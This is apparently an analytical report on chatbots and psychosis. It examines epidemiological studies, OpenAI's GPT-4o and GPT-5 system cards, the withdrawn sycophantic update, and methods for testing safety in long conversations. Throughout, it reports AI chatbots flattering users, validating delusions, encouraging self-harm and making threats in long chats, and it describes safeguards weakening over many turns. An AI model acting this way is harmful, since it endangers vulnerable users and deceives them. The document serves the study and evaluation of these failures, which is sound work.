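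The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 who received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues write that this converges with OpenAI's figures, but, like the Danish figure, it measures something different. They also describe the 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, although the 215,712 include people treated for anything from anxiety to addiction. If one in twenty of them had a psychotic disorder, the share among patients with such a disorder would be about 0.26%.

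The timing of the cases is weak evidence about GPT-4o's role. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 interactions were recorded after that model's release in May 2024. But 57% of the study period came after the release, and ChatGPT gained users throughout, so most of the cases would have come after it whichever model people were using.

### What surveys can add

Hospital records miss people who never seek treatment. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 1,003 American adults aged 18 to 25, recruited through a website that pays research participants. Buck and Maheux used a standard questionnaire to divide respondents into groups at low and elevated risk of psychosis. A high score warrants a clinical assessment but is not a diagnosis.

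People at elevated risk and the others were about equally likely to have tried AI chatbots. Among the 846 who had, 22% of those at elevated risk used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. Those at elevated risk were about twice as likely to see a chatbot as a therapist (46% vs. 22%). More of them agreed that AI could reveal that they were special, unique or powerful (28% vs. 9%), and that it gave them facts about how others were working to harm them (17% vs. 3%).

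The survey can't show whether chatbots gave anyone these ideas. A suspicious person is likely to agree with suspicious statements about AI, just as they would with suspicious statements about neighbors. Heavy use might worsen symptoms, symptoms might lead to heavy use, or loneliness might lead to both. The abstract also lists long use among the differences between the groups, but the results show no reliable difference in the share whose sessions usually last more than half an hour (13% versus 10%). Session length matters because the worst conversations reported in the press were extremely long.

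In a larger survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Those figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, which covers what users of one product wrote in one week, not what the chatbot replied. They also depend on what adolescents count as encouragement, and false alarms could inflate them. If 5% of respondents ticked boxes at random on a yes-or-no question, about 2.5% of the sample would report an event that never happened to them. That wouldn't account for most of the 14.7%, but researchers would need to compare such answers with the respondents' chat logs before anyone could treat the figure as a rate of harm.

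### Does the chatbot supply the theme or the illness?

Patients have long incorporated the technology around them into their delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary from October 2025, compares chatbots to the radio, television and online platforms that earlier patients believed were sending them messages. On this view, someone who now believes there is a spirit in ChatGPT would once have believed the newsreader was speaking to them, and would have become ill either way. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the recent coverage could partly be a moral panic. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI likewise said that their son's illness began before he used ChatGPT.

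The Vanderbilt records offer some support for this. They include as many patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use as patients whose psychosis was made worse by a chatbot. People can also have delusions about technology without conversing with it. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* cites patients who thought that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts.

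Psychiatrists who blame chatbots reply that a chatbot, unlike a radio, can answer the patient. A patient who thinks a newsreader is sending him a message has to supply the message himself, while a chatbot will write it for him at any hour and adapt it to his objections. Augustin and colleagues argue that AI may for this reason take an active part in constructing a delusion, which earlier technology could not do. Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots appear to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions and paranoia. He thinks enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

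The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the commentary that calls AI psychosis nothing new also calls sycophancy hazardous, on the grounds that a clinician should never collude with a delusion. Even if a person would have had an episode anyway, a chatbot could still do a good deal of harm. It might bring the episode on two years earlier, prolong the illness, or lead the person to act on a belief that would otherwise have remained a worry.

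There is fairly good evidence that chatbots worsen some existing or emerging illnesses. It includes transcripts, clinicians' judgments and experiments in which models reinforce simulated delusions. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would never otherwise have had it is much weaker, and comes from a handful of cases in which doctors found no earlier illness. Pierre and colleagues warn that press reports may describe people as having no psychiatric history because nobody took a careful clinical history.

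### People whom chatbots help

Østergaard and his colleagues also found notes on 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. That is nearly as many as the 38 possible cases of harm. The notes don't establish that the 32 benefited or that the 38 were harmed, but counting only one group would be misleading.

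The evidence of benefit is better for chatbots designed as treatment. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations in which Woebot and Wysa seemed to reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety, though it describes the evidence as preliminary. Buck and Maheux cite a randomized trial in which a generative AI chatbot did better than a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it receive no treatment, but for many people with depression, no treatment is the realistic alternative.

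These results don't transfer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't design as therapy, or to people with psychosis. Yet general chatbots are the kind most people use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States in which between 25% and 50% of respondents used them for mental health, although some of those surveys asked only people who already used chatbots. With so many users, chatbots could help slightly on average while severely harming a few people, and a study that reported only the average would miss that harm.

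### A study that could decide

Comparing rates of psychosis before and after ChatGPT appeared would probably miss a modest effect. A region of 1.4 million people with 25 new cases per 100,000 inhabitants a year would average 350 cases annually, and chance alone would often move that number by 20 or so. A 5% increase would be indistinguishable from this variation. Cannabis use and changes in diagnosis could also produce a rise.

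Studies that follow chatbot users over time would give better evidence. Bergson and colleagues call for ones that include chat logs, which would show whether a validating reply tends to come before a user's belief grows stronger. But an emerging illness changes what a person types, and therefore what the chatbot replies, so the order of events could still mislead.

A randomized trial avoids that problem. Researchers could recruit existing chatbot users from clinics for people at high risk of psychosis. Half would keep the ordinary product, and the other half would get a version that gently questions unusual beliefs, encourages sleep and suggests talking to someone. Clinicians who didn't know which version each person had would assess everyone monthly, treat anyone who became ill, and record sleep, drug use and medication. Nobody would have to use a more dangerous chatbot than the one they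 had already chosen.

If chatbots only supply the theme of delusions, psychosis should be about as common and as severe in both groups, and only the content of the delusions should differ. If chatbots worsen illness, people using the ordinary product should hold their delusions more firmly, have longer episodes or refuse treatment more often. If chatbots also start illness, that group should have more new cases, and the gap should persist for years rather than close as people in the other group fall ill later. A trial with about 700 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the safer version cut the share of people developing psychosis within a year from 15% to 10%.

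Such a trial would reveal little about people with no known risk, because psychosis is so rare among them that detecting a 10% reduction from 25 cases per 100,000 would take about six million people in each group. OpenAI may already have the data for a rougher test. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, everyone still using that model lost it, whatever their state of mind. With users' consent, researchers could link their accounts to health records and check whether hospital admissions then fell more among these users than among people who had already switched models. They would have to allow for the distress that losing GPT-4o caused users who had grown attached to it.

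## Why OpenAI's safety reports did not show the behavior

By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). More than a year earlier, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits, that gave readers no reason to expect these cases.

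OpenAI may not have looked for the behavior, may have looked and missed it, or may have known about it and not published what it knew. The evidence points to different explanations for different parts of the problem.

### Checking a card against a known failure

The check starts with a documented exchange. On March 27, 2025, for example, ChatGPT asked Adam Raine not to leave out a sign that would have alerted his family. To find out whether a system card could have revealed that risk, a reader can ask:

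1. Which test comes closest to this exchange, and what kind of reply would fail it?
2. Did the test score the reply to one message, or replies within a conversation?
3. How many turns did the conversation have?
4. Was memory on?
5. Which version of the model did the developer test, and did the user have the same one?

If the card doesn't include the answer to one of these questions, its score isn't evidence about that condition. A perfect score on a test of unknown length doesn't show whether the model is safe at turn 400.

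### The GPT-4o card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* is dated August 8, 2024, almost three months after the model's release. Most of it concerns the new voice feature. For text and images, OpenAI reports in a footnote no additional risks beyond those it had described for earlier models. Brooks typed his 90,000 words, so he was using ChatGPT in a way whose risks OpenAI thought it had already described.

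The test closest to the Raine case is in an appendix. It measures how often the model avoids unsafe replies about self-harm, a category OpenAI describes as self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 1.0, the maximum, in both text and audio. OpenAI says it converted its existing text tests to speech for the voice model and had a program grade transcripts of the replies. It doesn't report the number of test items, their length, the memory setting, or whether each item was a single message.

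A test with few items can easily miss a rare failure. If a model passes all 300 items, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Most scores in the table have two decimals, so a score of 1.0 may also be 99.5% rounded up. A model that fails on 0.1% of turns, as in the earlier example, would probably score 1.0 on this test and still fail at least once in most 1,000-turn conversations.

The test also checked for instructions, and ChatGPT's reply in the March 27 exchange contained none. The reply might well have passed, no matter how many turns came before it.

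The test in the card closest to Brooks's delusion measured political persuasion. OpenAI had more than 3,800 people listen to an audio clip or hold a conversation, either with GPT-4o or with a person. It measured how far their party preferences moved and questioned them again a week later. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person. So in 2024 OpenAI already had a way to measure whether talking to its model changes what people believe. But this test measured how well the model could push people toward an opinion, whereas ChatGPT mostly took up Brooks's own ideas and expanded them.

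OpenAI also hired more than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, to look for problems between March and June 2024. They held only single-turn conversations in the first of four phases, both single-turn and multi-turn conversations in the second, and multi-turn conversations in the last two. Self-harm was one of the subjects they tested. OpenAI therefore examined multi-turn conversations before it published the card, but it did not report this work's self-harm results or how long the conversations were. The testers may have missed the problem, or their conversations may never have reached 50 turns.

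OpenAI discussed emotional reliance but did not measure it. Some early users told the model things like "This is our last day together". OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to study what might happen over longer periods. It also warned that a model that remembers details about a user could create "over-reliance and dependence".

### The GPT-5 card and the 73.5% figure

The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", and that the model did much worse in tests that ran over several turns. The original complaint already made the first allegation, as *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reported on the day of the filing. The *First Amended Complaint* gives figures of 100% for single prompts and 73.5% for multi-turn conversations. The lawyers attribute both to the system card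 for GPT-5, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2025.

Several similar figures are in circulation, and they come from different documents:

| Score for self-harm instructions | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | GPT-4o, as of August 2024 | GPT-4o card |
| 100%, single prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-5 card, as cited in the amended complaint |
| 73.5%, multi-turn | GPT-4o | GPT-5 card, as cited in the amended complaint |
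| 80.5%, harder test set | GPT-5, version of August 15, 2025 | October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card |

The 80.5% score is for a version that OpenAI released eight days after the original GPT-5 card, so it does not come from that card.

The 100% matches the score in the GPT-4o card. The lawyers infer that this score came from single prompts, writing only that the GPT-5 card "suggests" it. The inference is reasonable, because they quote OpenAI describing its newer test as having "multiple rounds of prompt input and model response within the same conversation". But the phrase "almost entirely" leaves out the red teamers, who held multi-turn conversations in three of their four phases.

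The drop to 73.5% doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, because the newer test was also harder. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and the error rates don't represent ordinary use. In the card for GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI describes such tests as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. If the August 2025 version was similar, GPT-4o's score reflects the difficult subject matter, the earlier bad replies and the length together.

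The figure is the share of replies that avoided disallowed content. The lawyers also call it a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but a model could identify a dangerous request and still answer it.

Even so, 73.5% is a poor score. By the lawyers' figures, GPT-4o gave a disallowed reply in more than a quarter of these difficult conversations, a year after OpenAI had published a perfect score on the same subject. OpenAI tested for the problem, found it and published the result 19 days before the Raines sued and before it admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That makes it hard to argue, as the lawyers do, that the company "actively concealed" the problem until they exposed it. Their argument would be much stronger if discovery showed that OpenAI had run the multi-turn test on GPT-4o in 2024 and withheld the result. If it first ran the test in the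 summer of 2025, it had not checked for the problem before then.

### No standard test for delusions or emotional reliance

On August 4, three days before the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but called such cases rare. It had worked with more than 90 physicians to write scoring guides for "complex, multi-turn conversations".

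According to the October addendum, the GPT-5 card said that OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. So when OpenAI released GPT-5, it knew about the failure and had disclosed it in a blog post, but had no standard test for it.

On October 27 OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and "non-suicidal mental health emergencies", which include psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI reported in the card for GPT-5.1, its next model, that its pre-release tests now included both new subjects.

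OpenAI also ran the new tests on the August version of GPT-5. Only 27.3% of its replies were acceptable on the mental health test, and 50.7% on the emotional reliance test. The scores were low partly because OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly. But if the tests had existed in August, the GPT-5 card would have given readers a reason to worry about delusions.

The delay is partly excusable because the behavior is hard to test for. A test needs an agreed standard, and the clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If they used "desirable" and "undesirable" about equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That would be no better than the agreement among the people who labeled Moore and colleagues' chat logs.

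But OpenAI published its results in October despite this disagreement, so it evidently didn't require perfect agreement. It had also been researching emotional reliance since 2024 but had not made it part of the checks it ran before releasing a model.

### One card and five updates

A system card describes a model at one point in time, but OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT. Between May 2024 and May 2025, it released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. The company has said it publishes safety results in system cards for "big new launches". Updates came with release notes, which it later admitted said too little about the changes.

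Adam Raine died eight months after OpenAI published the GPT-4o card. By then he was probably using a version released in late March 2025, although only his account records could confirm this. The perfect self-harm score is for a much older version. Anyone who cites that score as evidence about the chatbot he used, whether to defend OpenAI or to accuse it of faking a result, would have to show that the updates between the two versions made no difference.

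OpenAI wrote GPT-5's card before anyone had used the model for long, which may explain the card's gaps. But GPT-4o had already been in public use for almost three months when its card appeared, so OpenAI could have included what it had learned from those users' text conversations. Three months might still have been too short to see much, because Raine didn't start using ChatGPT regularly until September 2024.

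Memory made the published tests even less representative. According to the Raines' lawyers, OpenAI turned memory on by default and Raine left it on. OpenAI wrote in its account of an April 2025 update that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI had therefore looked at memory by then, but it gave no figures, so readers can't tell how many cases it examined.

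OpenAI ran safety tests on the updates but didn't publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests detected the behavior.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The April 2025 update is the best-documented example of a model with a known fault getting through OpenAI's checks. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later added accounts from employees.

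Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to a small number of users and comparing how they responded. Users preferred the replies from the winner, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees.

The formal tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, also gave favorable results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had published rules instructing its models to avoid it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

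The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The dates and wording of those messages would show which account is closer to the truth.

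OpenAI released the update despite what it called "subjective flags" because the metrics were favorable and trial users had liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it later wrote. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

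By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

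The A/B test then repeated the mistake made in training. Both relied on users' approval, so flattery would improve the results of both. The staff's conversations with HH were the only part of the process that didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the model.

OpenAI had no automatic test for sycophancy. Its staff noticed at least part of the problem, but the company released HH without telling users about their concerns, which it published a week later, after the complaints. This shows that OpenAI had a warning about flattery before the release, but not that anyone there expected HH to reinforce delusions.

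The withdrawn update, HH, can't explain the best-known cases. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it, and Brooks's long conversation began more than a week after the company started withdrawing it. Both more likely used the late-March version, GG, or one close to it.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored GG, which it described as an earlier version "with more balanced responses". GG was more balanced than HH, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on social media that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI knew that the model it was restoring was also too sycophantic, but its detailed account of the episode doesn't mention this.

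In an earlier statement, on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and had not allowed enough for changes in how people use ChatGPT over time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum. OpenAI was explaining why the model had become too flattering. A user may like a reply today but be worse off for it in a month, and a thumbs-up doesn't record that. The statement doesn't show that OpenAI knew its safeguards were less reliable late in a conversation.

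In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when they were hard to measure and the other results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

### What staff had noticed

Some OpenAI employees had worried about vulnerable users since 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Steven Adler recalled that some users of Replika, an app for creating AI companions that used OpenAI's technology, had come to depend on their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

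OpenAI employees argued about whether Replika was too risky or whether adults should be free to use it. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Krueger's statement is good evidence that OpenAI knew the general danger, and the plaintiffs can use it to argue that harm to vulnerable users was foreseeable. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because she had tested a model from several years earlier and OpenAI says it trained its later models to withhold self-harm instructions. Her results can't show that anyone knew this training would fail in long conversations.

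A warning specifically about long conversations came in 2023, when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In extended conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, which he reported publicly. This led to another discussion inside OpenAI about how a model that behaves in unintended ways might manipulate people. The company therefore knew that a chatbot could behave very differently in a long conversation. It is unclear why OpenAI didn't make long conversations a standard part of its tests during the next two years.

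Voice mode prompted a proper study in 2024. Some outside testers had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Using voice made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes, but those who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average.

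OpenAI published a study that found a warning sign among its heaviest users. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, but the result was a reason to study those users more closely. OpenAI still did not require new models to pass a test for emotional reliance.

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the issue "on our radar" as behavior the company hadn't seen before.

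Of the public evidence on delusions, these emails come closest to showing that OpenAI knew of a problem and did not publish it. OpenAI first acknowledged in August, about five months after the emails arrived, that GPT-4o had failed to recognize signs of delusion. But the company could not tell from an enthusiastic user's email how common the problem was or what caused it, and it may have needed time to find out. Judging how serious the delay was would require knowing what Altman's staff concluded and whether they told the people deciding on HH in April.

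By June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was giving colleagues a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Some colleagues told him about the troubles of their friends and relatives.

### Why OpenAI did not find it in users' chats

OpenAI holds the conversations that reporters had to collect one user at a time. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and in early 2025 the company was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

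The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises and psychotic episodes after May 2024. They make the claim "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but don't yet have proof. But if nobody was searching the conversations for signs of distress, the company may have had the conversations but not the statistics the lawyers describe.

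Privacy partly explains why the reports did not show the behavior. Most people would object to OpenAI's staff reading what they had typed about a divorce, and the company has cited privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm cases to the police. It could avoid reading chats by relying on totals, such as how many replies users rated highly and how often users came back.

Those totals can make a delusional spiral look like a success. Brooks bought a subscription in his first week and wrote to ChatGPT for 21 days. Raine's use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. A company that saw only these numbers would conclude that both users liked the product.

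But a program can search for signs of distress without a person reading every chat, and by March 2025 OpenAI and its partners at MIT had built classifiers for emotional content. After the release of GPT-5, Heidecke's team analyzed a sample of conversations to estimate how many users were in distress, and OpenAI published the estimates in October. Since OpenAI could do this in the autumn, privacy probably did not prevent it from doing so in the spring.

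Privacy does limit what happens after a program flags a conversation, since a person may have to read it to judge it. The OpenAI team that does this is tiny and can't keep up with the volume of disturbing messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. OpenAI is also using AI to do more of the reading. Its alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations and explain what went wrong, including some problems that users apparently couldn't perceive. That could help with delusions, because someone who believes the chatbot is unlikely to complain about it.

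### Commercial pressure

The Raines' lawyers blame competition with Google. They allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on May 14, so he moved the release of GPT-4o up to May 13. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. One employee said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

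There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hurried the release, including criticism from people who worked there. But the hurry is a weaker explanation for the missing tests, because much of the criticism came from or concerned the team that checks for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. With another month, that team would probably have tested those risks more thoroughly but still not tested whether the model would agree with a user's delusions, such as one man's belief that he had broken the world's encryption.

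The GPT-4o system card also suggests that haste does not explain the missing tests. Outside testers worked from early March, about ten weeks before the release, until late June. OpenAI then had until August to add whatever it thought was missing, but the card still included no test of delusions and no score for emotional reliance. The public record contains no sign that OpenAI had planned either one and then skipped it for lack of time.

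Commercial pressure explains the HH decision better. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made the rate at which people return to the product an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. OpenAI acknowledged that favorable signals from users had outweighed its testers' doubts. This doesn't show that anyone knowingly chose profit over safety. OpenAI wrote that it had taken users' approval as evidence that the model was good for them, though its need for people to come back gave it a reason to believe that.

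OpenAI denies designing ChatGPT to hold people's attention. In its August 4 post, it wrote that less time spent in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, though the company also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. She also said the company had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

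The pressure continued after GPT-5, which experts considered safer but some users found cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo was written too late to explain what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 cards. To show that commercial pressure caused those omissions, the plaintiffs would need an earlier document in which someone rejected a proposed test of long conversations because of a deadline or growth target.

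## How long conversations are tested now

OpenAI added delusions and emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and several university teams have published scores for long conversations, ranging from 3% to 100%. Both the models and the tests differ, so a reader who doesn't know how a team built its test can't tell whether a good score means the model is safe or the test was easy.

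### Choices that shape the score

The user's messages in a test can come from real chat logs, a script or a second model. Real logs contain messages that testers wouldn't think to invent, but they are scarce, and the available ones mostly come from people who reported harm. A script gives every model the same messages but can't react to replies. Many teams now use a second model as a simulated user that follows a written persona. It can hold thousands of conversations cheaply, though Moore and colleagues suspect that simulations have difficulty producing messages as peculiar as those in real logs.

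With a fixed history, the model writes a reply at a chosen point in a recorded conversation, and the next user message comes from the recording regardless of what the model wrote. Every model faces the same situation, which makes comparisons fair, but a model gets no credit for calming the user down. In a live exchange, a simulated user responds to the model, so one bad reply can lead to a worse one, as in a real spiral. But two models end up in different conversations, so the simulated user may account for part of the gap between their scores. OpenAI announced live tests in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A week later, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it explained that live exchanges could reveal problems that emerge only in long conversations, and that its models had scored near the maximum on some older tests.

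Longer conversation histories cost more to run and are harder to anonymize. Moore and colleagues kept their main test to 20 messages at a time partly so that people could check each stretch for names. A test across several sessions also needs a functioning memory feature or a substitute.

Most teams have a model grade the replies, because there are too many for people to read. Human graders bring clinical judgment, but they disagree. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others cared more about keeping the patient talking or about cultural context.

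Teams could also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) has separate criteria for whether a reply validates a delusion, adds to it, challenges it, or stigmatizes the user by labeling their beliefs as symptoms. OpenAI has published an example of a good reply to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user that the experience "can be a sign your brain is overloaded". A strict grader might count that as labeling, so a reply OpenAI considers good could lose marks in another team's test.

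### The same warning signs, together or spread out

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether models notice distress that a user reveals gradually. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, the user asks for everyday help, such as answering a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg, and mentions five worrying details. The support workers decided that the chatbot's reply at turn 21 should finish the task and gently suggest support in milder cases, and put the task aside in more serious ones.

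In one version all five details appear together at turn 21, and in the other they are spread through the conversation. The versions are the same length, so length can't explain a difference between them.

| Models | Met the standard, details together | Met the standard, details scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

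In the scattered version, no single message is alarming enough to set off a safeguard, and most of the models didn't connect the details. Peart and colleagues cite a smaller study with a similar result: three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received all of a user's messages in one prompt, but in only 50.0% when the same messages came over five turns. OpenAI admitted a different weakness in August 2025, when it described a safeguard that works early in a conversation and fails later.

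The standard is demanding, and it reflects the judgment of three people. The team also scored only the reply at turn 21, so a model that went back to the recipe could fail even if its reply at turn 12 included a question about the user's sleep. But these limits apply to both versions of the conversation, so they don't explain why four of the models did so much worse when the details were scattered.

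### OpenAI's results of October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three subjects. A model graded the replies against OpenAI's own written rules. OpenAI also estimated how much the rate of bad replies had fallen in real use, and asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o.

| Subject | August version complied | October version complied | Fall in bad replies, test | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies, clinicians (from GPT-4o) |
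|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The fourth column shows the relative drop from the second column to the third. On mental health, for example, bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%.

All of these figures show an improvement, but the size of the improvement varies. On mental health and emotional reliance, the automated test shows a much larger gain than real use does, and the clinicians saw the smallest gain. Part of the difference must come from the fact that the clinicians used GPT-4o as their baseline. OpenAI's method could also explain some of it. The company used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may improve more by those guides than in the judgment of a psychiatrist who has never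 read them.

The score of 92% means that OpenAI's grader judged 92% of the replies to comply with OpenAI's rules. Any given clinician might approve of a different share, because the clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. This was its first published figure on the problem it had admitted two months earlier. OpenAI did not say how many turns the conversations had, and the accompanying chart covers requests for self-harm instructions. The result is therefore encouraging evidence about how the models respond when a user asks for a method late in a conversation, but it is little evidence about how they respond to someone in the third week of a mathematical delusion.

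### Safety summaries and gains without a baseline

In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how ChatGPT could consider warning signs from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes its solution. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. If someone says on Monday that they want to die and asks an ambiguous question about medication on Thursday, the note could change how the chatbot interprets the question.

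OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separately from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. Its graders gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors matter because a false note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal, and the average doesn't show how many notes were badly wrong. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, so any false alarms were too rare or too mild to bother most people.

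The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. A user like Allan Brooks would probably not have triggered a note, because for most of his conversation he was enthusiastic and threatened nobody.

OpenAI reported that safe replies to suicide and self-harm cases in long single conversations "improved by 50%", but did not report how often the model had replied safely before. Without that baseline, the figure doesn't show how many replies are still unsafe. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe.

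The missing baseline can't have been just anything, though, because no model can reply safely more than 100% of the time. If the rate rose by half, it can't have started above 67%. The same reasoning gives a limit for each of OpenAI's four figures:

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% |
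| Self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% |

So before the update, the model failed at least a third of the self-harm cases in long single conversations. These limits also hold if OpenAI meant percentage points. They don't hold if it meant that unsafe replies fell by half, because safe replies could then have risen from 90% to 95%. That reading is unlikely, since OpenAI described the measure as how often the model gave the intended safe response.

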